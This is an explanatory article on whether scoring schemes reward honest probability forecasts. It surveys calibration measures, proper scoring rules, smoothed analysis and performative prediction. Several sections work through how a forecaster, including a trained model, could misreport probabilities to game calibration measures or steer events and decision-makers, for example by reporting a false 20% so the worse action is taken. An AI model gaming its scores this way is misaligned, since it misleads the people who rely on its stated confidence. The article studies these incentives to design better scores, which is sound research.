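# Do honesty incentives for AI systems depend on assuming a noisy world?

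## Honest forecasts, calibration and the kinds of noise

A scoring scheme for probability forecasts compares the probabilities a forecaster reported with the events that followed, and returns a number. The forecaster may be a meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain, a neural network that gives a 40% chance that a tumour is malignant, or a language model that gives a 90% chance that its own answer is right. People who act on these forecasts want them to match what the forecaster believes. A scheme provides an honesty incentive if a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by reporting something other than its beliefs.

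Whether honesty incentives depend on assuming a noisy world varies with the scheme and with what "noise" means, which is not fully settled. Some schemes provide an incentive for honesty in every environment. Others provide it only approximately, or lose it in environments designed to defeat them but regain it when a little randomness is added.

### Truthful reports and calibration

The basic setting is a sequence of T events, each of which either happens (1) or does not (0). Before each event, the forecaster sees all the earlier outcomes and reports a probability. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of incentives in this setting in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. They assume that the forecaster knows the process behind the events, so that after any history it can work out the probability of the next one. That probability is the truthful report. The assumption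 is deliberately generous, to separate the forecaster's incentives from its competence. If a forecaster who knows the right probability still gains by reporting a different one, the score is at fault.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) allows a second reading, in which the probability is the forecaster's subjective belief and may differ from the true one. "Truthful" then means sincere, so a doctor who believes the risk is 40% and reports 40% is truthful, even if a better doctor would have put it at 70%. The mathematics does not change, because a forecaster comparing two possible reports can compute their expected scores only from its own beliefs.

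Calibration is agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days and a 20% chance on ten others. If it rains on seven of the first ten days and two of the other ten, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If it rains on only five of the first ten, each of those ten forecasts was too high by 0.2. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, though. In the perfectly calibrated case it rained on nine days out of twenty, so a forecaster who gave 45% every day would also be perfectly calibrated, but would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

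A calibration measure turns the whole record of T reports and T outcomes into one number that measures how far the record is from calibration. Errors are totals over all T forecasts unless the words "per forecast" appear. A fair coin typically lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, give or take 5, and 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, give or take 50. If a forecaster truthfully reports 50% each time, the typical total error therefore grows from 5 to 50, while the error per forecast falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The trouble with calibration measures begins with the fact that even a perfectly informed and perfectly honest forecaster will look somewhat miscalibrated through luck alone.

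### When a measure is truthful

Haghtalab and colleagues require a calibration measure to be complete and sound before they consider its incentives. Completeness means that accurate forecasts get a low error. A forecaster who reports 1 before every event that happens and 0 before every event that does not must get an error of exactly 0. One who reports the right probability for repeated tosses of a single coin, fair or biased, must get an error that becomes negligible per forecast as the number of forecasts T grows, written o(T). Soundness means that bad forecasts get a high error. If the forecaster reports 0 before every event that happens and 1 before every event that does not, or keeps reporting 60% for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the error must grow at least in proportion to T, written Ω(T). *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) adds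 to completeness the requirement that any perfectly calibrated record have a negligible error per forecast.

Neither condition concerns incentives. Truthfulness does, but it is easy to achieve on its own. A measure that gives everyone an error of 0 creates no reason to lie, though it also provides no information. The question is whether one measure can have all three properties.

To define truthfulness, take any process that could generate the events and let OPT stand for the lowest expected error that any reporting strategy can achieve on it, honest or otherwise. A measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every process,

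expected error of truthful reports ≤ α × OPT + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, no strategy beats honesty. With α = 2 and β = 10, if the best strategy for a process has an expected error of 50, truthful reports may have an expected error of up to 110. The truthfulness gap is the difference between the expected error of truthful reports and that of the best dishonest strategy, so here it could be as large as 60. Papers often give the gap instead as a pair of numbers, an upper bound on the error of some strategy and a lower bound on the error of truthful reports. When β is 0, the definition is most demanding where the best strategy's expected error is also 0, since truthful reports must then have no error.

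Exact truthfulness (α = 1 and β = 0) would be preferable, but Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure for sequences can achieve it, even when the events are independent. Proper scoring rules, which score each forecast separately, are exactly truthful but not complete. The proof relies on rare histories in which bad luck makes an honest record look badly miscalibrated and a false report would repair it. The gain from lying that the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially with T, so the incentive to lie may be far too small to matter. Good measures therefore differ from bad ones in the size of the reward for dishonesty and how it grows with T.

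### Four things called noise

The most familiar kind of noise is outcome noise, the randomness in whether an event happens, given its probability. A coin with a 70% chance of heads lands tails about three times in ten. The variance of an outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Noise in the probability itself restricts the environment without making the forecaster less informed. Suppose the environment's target probability for the next event is exactly 0.5, but the actual probability lands somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The forecaster learns the actual value, say 0.53, so 0.53 is the truthful report. Whether the event happens is still a matter of chance. Qiao and Zhao suggest that this kind of noise could arise in practice when the forecaster picks up side information about the event, which shifts the probability by an amount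 that nobody could have arranged exactly.

A scorer can also add its own randomness. It might toss a coin for each forecast after the fact and count only the forecasts that got heads. The events may be as orderly or as hostile as before, but the forecaster no longer knows which of its reports will count together. The scorer may even average over all possible tosses instead of making them, which removes luck from the scoring and leaves the forecaster's expected score unchanged.

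Finally, a forecaster may be unsure about something that is already settled. When a doctor gives a 40% chance that a tumour is malignant, the 40% describes the doctor's knowledge, since the tumour already either is or isn't malignant. Many questions that people ask language models are like this, such as the year a treaty was signed. Ignorance affects a forecaster's choice of report just as outcome noise does, because in both cases the forecaster averages its score over possibilities it cannot tell apart. The long-run results can differ, however. Over many tosses of a coin with a known probability of heads, the share of heads approaches that probability, but a model can be sincerely 90% sure of each of a thousand answers and right about only six hundred. A score that rewards sincerity gives that model no reason to report anything other than 90%, as long as its beliefs stay the same.

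### A deterministic world is not the worst case

Honesty is easiest to guarantee in a world without noise, provided the forecaster knows the process. If every event has probability 0 or 1 given what came before, the truthful reports are all 0s and 1s and match the outcomes exactly. A measure that is complete in the sense of Haghtalab and colleagues gives these reports an error of 0. No strategy can get a lower error, so honesty is optimal under every such measure, even one that works badly in other settings.

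A worst-case environment is one that an adversary picks, without restriction, to make a guarantee fail. If the forecaster is well informed and the measure is complete, the guarantee can fail only with outcome noise, so the adversary has to use it. The adversary chooses the probabilities, and will set some of them to 1/2 if that does the most damage. The definition of truthfulness covers all such environments because it applies "for every process".

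The argument depends on the forecaster knowing the facts. If the world is deterministic but the forecaster does not know what will happen, its beliefs contain probabilities between 0 and 1, and as far as it can tell, it may be facing one of the damaging processes.

In an older use of "adversary" in this literature, the adversary picks each outcome after seeing the earlier forecasts, and the forecaster does not know its plan. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998, as Haghtalab and colleagues recount, that a forecaster can still keep its calibration error per forecast negligible. That result shows what a forecaster can do, but not whether one who knows the probabilities would want to report them.

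### Worst-case and smoothed analysis

The habit of judging a guarantee by its worst case comes from the study of algorithms. Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by its performance on the least favourable input of a given size. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, counts generality as a main benefit, since a good worst-case guarantee spares users from having to know which inputs matter to them. The drawback is that it implies what Roughgarden calls the "Murphy's Law" data model, in which someone has picked the input to hurt the algorithm in use. Roughgarden finds this model rather paranoid outside security applications.

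The best-known example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for linear programming, the task of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints (such as finding the most profitable mix of products from limited materials). The constraints define a many-sided solid, or polyhedron. The method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the objective until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice it routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables. Average-case analysis, which assumes random inputs, gave more favourable results, but random linear programs look little like the ones people solve in practice.

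Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a mixture of the two. An adversary picks any linear program it likes. Nature then adds a small, independent Gaussian (bell-curve) error to every number in the constraints, coefficients and limits alike, and leaves the objective alone. The smoothed complexity of an algorithm is its expected running time after the noise, given the adversary's most damaging choice before it:

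maximum over inputs x of E[running time on x + σ × noise],

where σ sets the size of the noise relative to the numbers in x. At σ = 0 this is worst-case analysis. When σ is very large the noise swamps the adversary's choice and an average case remains. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method the smoothed complexity is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ.

The reason is geometric. The method should gain a fair amount when it steps around a sharp corner, but may gain almost nothing at a nearly flat one. A nearly flat corner requires a very exact relation among the coefficients, which independent errors tend to destroy, so most corners are unlikely to be nearly flat after the noise is added. This is only the intuition, since the corners on the method's path might be unlike most corners. To deal with that, Spielman and Teng analysed a particular rule for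 choosing the next corner, under which the path follows the outline of the polyhedron's shadow on a plane. In an interview with SciLogs, *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeated Teng's description of the result, which was that nobody can build a slow example while wearing boxing gloves.

The theorem's bound grows as the amount of noise, σ, shrinks. The original bound was proportional to σ⁻³⁰, so halving the noise multiplied it by about a billion. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), Bach and Huiberts reduced this dependence to 1/√σ, so that halving the noise multiplies the bound by about 1.4, and showed that no simplex method can do substantially better.

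For methods that walk exactly from corner to corner, no rule for choosing corners can keep the walk short on every input, so a cleverer rule cannot make the noise unnecessary. This question was open until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. On some polyhedra, even the shortest route between two corners is longer than any polynomial bound allows. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, draws this consequence for the simplex method but sees little practical relevance in it, partly because the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

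It is less clear what the noise represents. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) find three interpretations in the literature (bad inputs are isolated, computers round numbers, measurements contain errors) and see problems with all of them. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. If noise is added only to the non-zero entries, the Klee–Minty example remains hard for the simplex method under one well-known rule for choosing corners. In one benchmark problem, independently changing some coefficients of a constraint by 0.1% made the old solution violate that constraint by 150% on average, which suggests that those coefficients were not noisy to begin with. Bach and colleagues propose putting the randomness in the solver instead. Practical implementations deliberately shift the limits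 of the constraints slightly, and with this and some other assumptions from practice, the simplex method provably runs in expected polynomial time. Designers of forecasting scores can similarly either assume that the world is noisy, which requires evidence, or add known randomness to the scoring themselves.

Semi-random models also combine chance with an adversary. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) contrasts smoothed analysis with one kind of semi-random model, in which an adversary alters a randomly generated input within limits. In smoothed analysis, the adversary chooses the input first and random noise then perturbs it.

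Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis to study linear programs, perturbing their constraints. Qiao and Zhao adapted the method to forecasting by perturbing the probability of each event. The adversary still chooses roughly how likely each event is, and can base this choice on all earlier outcomes, but it can no longer set the exact probability.

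## Scoring each forecast separately

The simplest way to reward honesty is to score each forecast on its own and add up the results. A rule for doing so is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p gets its best expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It charges the forecaster (r − x)², where r is the report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes p and reports r therefore expects to pay

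p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, and it is part of the expected penalty whatever the forecaster reports. Reporting r instead of p adds exactly (r − p)². If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is higher by 0.04, or (0.9 − 0.7)².

Misreporting a probability by 0.2 raises the expected penalty by 0.04 both for a fair coin, where outcome noise is greatest, and for an event that is certain to happen, where there is none. The guarantee therefore requires no noise of any kind. It also holds for sequences of forecasts. Each report enters only its own term of the total, so as long as reports don't influence the events, the forecaster does best by minimising each term separately, whatever has happened so far. Even if an adversary chooses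 each probability to do the most damage, misreporting cannot lower the expected penalty.

The logarithmic rule gives the forecaster a loss of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is the cross-entropy loss developers use to train large language models to predict text. The rule is also strictly proper, but the expected penalty for a misreport of the same size depends on the true probability. Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 adds about 0.154 to the expected loss, while reporting 0.7 for a fair coin adds only 0.087. Reporting 1 for an event with an 80% chance makes the expected loss infinite, because the event fails to happen one time in five and the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of zero.

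The two rules have the same geometry. An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty, plotted against p, is an arch that rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 at p = 1/2 and returns to 0. For any fixed report r, the expected penalty is a straight line in p that touches the arch at p = r and lies above it everywhere else, so honesty is optimal. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that every proper rule has this structure, with some curve of the same general shape in place of the Brier arch. Such a curve is always lowest at one of its ends, so under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster expects the smallest penalty when the event is certain or impossible. This is harmless as long as the forecaster cannot influence the event.

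### What an honest forecaster still pays

An honest forecaster who says 50% for each of 1,000 fair coin tosses receives a total Brier penalty of 250. A forecaster who says 90% for each of 1,000 events that have a 70% chance receives the same total on average. The first is as accurate as anyone could be and the second is badly overconfident, but nobody could tell which is which from the totals. The score combines the penalty due to chance with the penalty due to error, and separating them requires knowing the true probabilities.

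The Brier score is incomplete in this sense. Haghtalab and colleagues note that the honest forecaster's T/4 is only a constant factor below the largest possible total, T, and they show that every non-trivial proper rule has the same defect. Calibration measures are meant to fix this by pooling forecasts before comparing them with outcomes, so that most of the luck cancels. In the example, about half of the coins land heads, as forecast, but only about 700 of the other 1,000 events happen, where the forecasts implied 900. But pooling makes the effect of one report depend on the others, and the argument for honesty above relied on scoring each report separately.

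Gokul and colleagues combine a calibration measure with the Brier score. They subtract an allowance for ordinary bad luck from the calibration measure, counting anything below the allowance as zero, and add the average Brier score with a small weight that shrinks as T grows. Honest forecasters rarely have any calibration error left after the subtraction, so their penalty is mostly the Brier term, which no strategy can push below the honest level. With a weight of T^(−1/4), an honest forecaster of fair coins gets a penalty of 0.025 per forecast when T is 10,000 and 0.0025 when T is 100 million, so the measure is complete. It is not exactly truthful, but the factor by which a dishonest strategy can beat honesty approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

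### When a forecast changes later events

Everything so far assumes that forecasts do not affect events. If they do, even the Brier score can reward lying. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recall in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

Haghtalab and colleagues give an extreme example. The first event is the toss of a fair coin. If the forecaster reports 0 for it, none of the later events will happen, but after any other report, every later event is another independent coin toss. The forecaster knows all this in advance.

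An honest forecaster reports 1/2 for the first toss, so every later event is also a coin toss. Each toss adds a Brier penalty of 0.25, for a total of T/4. A dishonest forecaster reports 0 for the first toss and receives a penalty of 1 if it lands heads, or 0.5 in expectation. Every later event is then certain not to happen, so it truthfully reports 0 and receives no further penalty. Over 1,000 events, the expected penalty is 250 for the honest forecaster and 0.5 for the dishonest one. Lying gives a lower expected penalty whenever there are more than two events.

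The forecaster gains by making the world predictable. Its expected total is still the sum of the (r − p)² terms plus the sum of the variances. Honesty makes the (r − p)² terms zero, but the variances are no longer fixed, and a small lie at the start removes nearly all of them. The same trick works against a measure that scores random subsets of the forecasts, which Haghtalab and colleagues designed to resist dishonest strategies. They expect it to work against any natural calibration measure, because it requires only that the error from honest forecasts of coin tosses grow with T and that the error from one bad forecast followed by perfect ones not grow with T.

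Outcome noise creates the incentive to lie in this example, because without it there would be no variance to avoid. Making the probabilities slightly noisy would not help much. Suppose that after the lie each later event has a 5% chance of happening instead of none. The forecaster's expected penalty would then be 0.0475 per event, and over 1,000 events lying would lead to a total penalty of about 48, still far below 250.

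### When a forecast changes its own event

In the coin example, each event depends only on earlier reports, so it is clear what the truthful report would be. It is less clear when a forecast affects the event it predicts. A newspaper that publishes a high probability of a bank run may frighten depositors into one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this effect with a function f, where f(r) is the probability the forecaster would assign to the event after reporting r. They treat a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning f(r) = r, so that the forecast is still right once people have reacted to it.

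A proper scoring rule does not generally lead to fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any fixed point other than complete certainty, there is an f for which some other report scores better. This holds even if f has only one fixed point and the world responds less than one for one to the report. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes.

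Under the Brier score, a misreport of size d from a fixed point adds a penalty proportional to d². It also changes the event's probability, and therefore its variance, by an amount proportional to d. When d is small, d² is much smaller than d, so a small misreport in the direction that lowers the variance improves the expected score. The exceptions are points where the report has no influence on the event or where the variance curve is flat, as it is at a probability of 1/2.

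Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out the size of the lie in a simple model. The event would have probability p if nobody made a forecast, and a report r pulls it to αr + (1 − α)p. Here α measures the influence of the forecast. Reporting p is a fixed point, but under the Brier score the best report is

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

if α is below 1/2, or the nearest of 0 and 1 if the formula goes outside that range. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the best report is 0.8. The actual probability becomes 0.725 and the expected cost falls from 0.21 to 0.205. With α = 0.4, the best report is 1. The forecaster announces a certainty, the event has an 82% chance, and the expected cost is 0.18.

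Chan also considers audits that penalise the forecaster for straying from p. Heavier penalties bring the best report closer to p, but no finite penalty makes them equal unless p is 0, 1/2 or 1. If confident forecasts make the event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured, the forecaster gains by understating its confidence instead. Chan compared the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules (the last is another proper rule) and found no single best choice, so a scorer would need to know how people respond before picking one. Paying a flat fee and relying on audits alone makes honesty optimal in the model, but the auditor then needs some independent access to the right probability, and Chan doubts that the idea transfers to algorithms.

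### How large the distortion can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best report r differs from the resulting probability by at most L × |r − 1/2|. L is the sensitivity of the world to the forecast, meaning the most that the probability can move per unit change in the report. In the example with α = 0.25, the bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the gap between the report of 0.8 and the probability of 0.725. If L is 0.02, the gap cannot exceed one percentage point.

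They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using about 950 randomly generated linear influence functions. The average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and for a quarter of the functions it was above 0.138. The functions did not model any real market or audience, so the figures show only that sizeable distortions can occur without a specially chosen f.

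A different scoring rule can reduce the distortion. For yes-or-no events, given any limit on L, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best report is within any chosen tolerance of the resulting probability. These rules make the stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability, so the penalty for misreporting soon outweighs what the forecaster could gain by steering the event. But with L = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, a small error near 2/3 is penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. Halving the tolerance squares the ratio, to about 130,000. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about probabilities near 1/2. The researchers also prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule with this guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule has this guarantee, and some distortion remains, at least proportional to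 L when L is small.

Fixed points can be undesirable too. In a bank-run example from the same paper, the honest reports are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%. Among these reports, the score therefore favors 10% and 90% equally over 60%, although the difference between 10% and 90% matters to depositors. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier forum post on this work, suggests that a situation with a single fixed point is probably safer.

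Whether a trained model would exploit its influence depends on how it learns. Suppose developers repeatedly retrain it to match the outcomes its last forecasts produced, treating those outcomes as given. In the example with p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, a report of 0.9 makes the event's probability 0.75. The next model reports 0.75, which makes the probability 0.7125, and later reports approach the fixed point of 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts, because they do not reward a report for its effect on the event.

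*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could still arise. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select among whole models by their scores, which favours any that happen to steer events. A model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unintended way once it can affect outcomes, and future training methods might not use gradual updates.

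### Taking away the reward for predictability

One response is to ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of success for each action the decision-maker might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, each of these probabilities is fixed, so each forecast has a right answer. But the forecaster can still influence the choice. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If it instead reports 20% for the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.1875. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success, and the false forecast is never tested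 because nobody takes the better action. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule elicits correct forecasts when forecasts can influence which action is taken.

Their own remedy removes the variance from the score. If n trials of an action share the forecast r and a fraction m of them succeed, the forecaster's penalty is (m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1). On average this equals (r − p)², so an action's predictability doesn't lower the expected penalty. The method needs at least two comparable trials of every action the decision-maker takes, and it gives no incentive to be honest about actions not taken. With repeated trials of each event, it would also remove the gain in the coin example, but one-off events don't allow repeated trials.

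The decision-maker can also supply randomness. Chen and others proposed in 2011 that it should take every action with some positive probability and divide the score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose it follows the forecasts nine times out of ten. Dividing by 0.9 or 0.1 exactly offsets how often each action comes up, so the expected penalty is the sum of the Brier penalties for both actions, whichever action the forecaster steers the decision-maker towards. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and reporting 20% for the better action adds 0.09. This restores an exact guarantee using the decision-maker's noise rather than the world's. Hudson objects that people cannot credibly commit to taking a terrible action at random, even rarely, and that very small probabilities would require very large amounts of training data.

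Hudson instead proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the other. Both face the same variance, so it cancels. If one reports 20% for the better action while the other honestly reports 50%, a decision-maker who acts on the more favourable forecast takes that action anyway, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.09 lower. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about it. In a small simulation with eight actions, models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained against each other did not learn to steer the decision-maker.

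The proof assumes that both forecasters have the same beliefs. The latest extension, *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), keeps this assumption and uses pairs of models to identify which outcomes matter to a decision. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) proves a more restrictive result for forecasters with a private interest in the action. Under its conditions, if a mechanism asks only for beliefs and makes full honesty exactly optimal, the decision-maker must choose the same action whatever the forecast.

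### How contrived these cases are

Haghtalab and colleagues call their coin example highly contrived and suggest ruling it out by restricting how the environment may respond. They are right about the example itself, in which a single report removes all later uncertainty. For many questions, forecasts also have no influence on the outcome. For example, a language model's stated confidence does not change the right answer to a factual question, so the Brier score is a natural reward for training models to report their confidence.

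Forecasts often influence the events they predict, though. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes navigation systems that send so many drivers down the fastest route that it stops being the fastest, lenders whose forecasts of default raise interest rates and so make default more likely, and schools that use forecasts to decide which students need help to graduate, where the purpose is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) finds such effects wherever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. These examples show that forecasts affect events, but not that forecasters exploit this. To do so, a forecaster has to know about its influence or come out of a training process that rewards using it.

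If the influence is weak and limited to the event being forecast, the bound for the Brier score keeps the distortion small. Weak influence over many later events is a bigger problem. Suppose that in the coin example a first report of 0 only lowers the chance of each later event from 50% to 45%. The variance of each later event falls from 0.25 to 0.2475, which lowers the forecaster's expected penalty by 0.0025 per event. The lie adds 0.25 to the expected penalty on the first forecast, so the later reductions offset it after 100 events.

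## Calibration error on a sequence of coin flips and certain events

Under the Brier score, a forecaster can gain by lying only if its reports influence events. A calibration measure pools forecasts, so a forecaster that has no influence on events can also gain by lying, because its reports determine which forecasts are pooled together.

The best-known calibration measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, put all the events that received the same report r into one pool, add up the differences between outcome and report, ignore the sign of the total, and sum over the pools:

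ECE = Σ over reports r of | Σ over events given r of (x − r) |.

Ten forecasts of 70% followed by only five events, for example, contribute |5 − 7| = 2 to the ECE.

### A lie that cancels bad luck

Haghtalab and colleagues use a sequence of three-event blocks. The first event in each block is a fair coin toss (heads counts as 1), the second is certain not to happen, and the third is certain to happen. The forecaster knows this pattern. A dishonest forecaster reports 1/2 for the coin, as an honest one would, but also reports 1/2 for one of the other two events, chosen based on how the coin landed.

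| Forecaster | Coin | Certain 0 | Certain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dishonest, after heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Dishonest, after tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster's error comes only from the coins, because it is always right about the certain events. The number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the expected ECE is about 4. The dishonest forecaster reports 1/2 for two events in every block, and exactly one of them happens. Over the whole sequence, exactly 100 of the 200 events given 1/2 happen, so its ECE is exactly 0 however the coins land.

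The lie makes the forecasts much less useful, since half of the certain events now get a forecast of 50%. The total Brier score doubles from 25 to 50, because the dishonest forecaster is penalized 0.25 on 200 events instead of 100. Per forecast, lying lowers the ECE by about 0.013 and raises the Brier score by 0.083.

Lying raises the forecaster's Brier score less if it waits until the coin tosses are over. In a version that Gokul and colleagues describe, all the coin tosses come first, then all the events that are certain not to happen, then all those that are certain to happen. If the forecaster reports 1/2 for each of 100 coins and 54 land heads, it can then report 1/2 for eight of the events that won't happen. It has now reported 1/2 for 108 events, 54 of which happened, so the ECE is 0 again, and the Brier score rises only from 25 to 27.

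### Where the temptation comes from

A fully deterministic world that the forecaster understands is still the easy case because honest reports have an ECE of 0 there. In the example, outcome noise gives the honest forecaster an error it has an incentive to remove, and the predictable events give it a way to do so.

Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that every forecasting strategy has an expected ECE of at least order √T on fair coins alone. Honest reports have an error of the same order, so without the predictable events, a liar can improve on them by at most a constant factor. Under ECE, a mixture of noise and certainty is worse for honesty than either alone.

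The gap grows if the coins differ slightly. Suppose their probabilities of heads all lie between 49% and 51% but no two are equal. Each honest report on a coin is then in a pool of its own, where it misses the outcome by about 0.5, so the honest forecaster's ECE over 100 blocks rises from 4 to about 50. The dishonest forecaster can still get 0 by reporting 1/2 for every coin. In general, Haghtalab and colleagues show that the best strategy can have an ECE of 0 while honest reports have an error proportional to T. Small random shifts in the probabilities would increase the penalty for honesty under ECE, because they would make almost all the coins' probabilities different.

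### Smooth calibration error

The jump from 4 to 50 is a known defect of ECE. Tiny changes in the reports can change the error completely, because ECE treats 50% and 50.01% as unrelated. The smooth calibration error fixes this by weighting the differences between outcomes and reports:

smooth calibration error = maximum over f of Σ f(r)(x − r).

Here f assigns each possible report a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two reports can differ by no more than the reports do. For example, the weights of 50% and 51% differ by at most 0.01. An overestimate at one report therefore almost cancels an underestimate at a nearby one. With the slightly different coins, the honest forecaster's smooth calibration error is still about 4.

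Smoothing doesn't remove the incentive to lie, though. In the original example, the honest forecaster still gets about 4 and the dishonest one gets 0. Smoothing also makes lying possible in cases where ECE mostly prevents it, because a forecaster no longer needs events whose outcomes are certain to cancel its bad luck.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 10,000 fair coin tosses and honestly reports 50% for the first 5,000, of which 2,535 land heads, 35 more than forecast. It then reports 52%. Each further toss lowers the surplus by 0.02 on average, so the surplus should be gone after about 1,750 tosses. At that point, there have been 35 more heads than forecast at 50% and 35 fewer than forecast at 52%. Since the weights of these two reports differ by at most 0.02, the smooth calibration error is at most 35 × 0.02 = 0.7. An honest forecaster's error after the same 6,750 tosses would be about 33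 on average. The dishonest forecaster can then start again with the remaining tosses. Under ECE the same lie would be a mistake, because the tosses forecast at 50% and those forecast at 52% would each add 35 to the error.

Qiao and Zheng found this strategy for fair coins in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024). Haghtalab and colleagues extended it to every sequence of independent events whose probabilities the forecaster knows. The strategy keeps the smooth calibration error within a constant multiple of (log T)^(3/2). If all the probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, honest reports have an error of order √T. Ignoring constants, the strategy's bound is about 28 and the error of honest reports is 100 when T is 10,000. When T is 100 million, they are about 79 and 10,000.

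This theorem answers the objection that the three-event blocks are contrived. For smooth calibration error, honesty is far from optimal on every long sequence of independent events that each have some outcome noise. The theorem doesn't cover dependent events.

### Other measures

Haghtalab and colleagues checked several other measures and found that nearly all of them have the same weakness. The distance from calibration is the smallest total change to the reports that would make them perfectly calibrated. Interval calibration error pools reports that fall in the same interval and adds a penalty for wide intervals. Laplace-kernel calibration error resembles the smooth error but uses a different family of weights. Two further measures are based on regret. U-calibration error is the largest amount, across all bounded proper scoring rules, by which the best fixed report in hindsight would have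 lowered the forecaster's loss. Maximum swap regret allows a different replacement for each value the forecaster reported.

| Measure | Complete? | Sound? | Best strategy against honest reports, in a bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | 0 against order T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval and Laplace-kernel errors | Yes | Yes | 0 against order √T |
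| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | A constant against order √T |
| Smooth calibration error plus √T | No | Yes | Within a constant factor |
| Proper scoring rules | No | Yes | No gap |

Reducing the U-calibration error takes a different lie. Suppose 10,000 fair coin flips are followed by 10,000 events that are certain to happen. The honest forecaster has an expected error of at least 40, because always reporting 1 would have done better whenever heads outnumbered tails. The dishonest forecaster can't correct a surplus of heads later, since every later event will happen. It therefore reports 5/8 for every coin, so the number of heads almost certainly falls short of its forecasts, by about 1,250. It keeps reporting 5/8 for the certain events, each of which reduces the shortfall by 3/8. After about 3,300 of them the shortfall is gone, and it switches to reporting 1. Its expected error is at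 most about 4.

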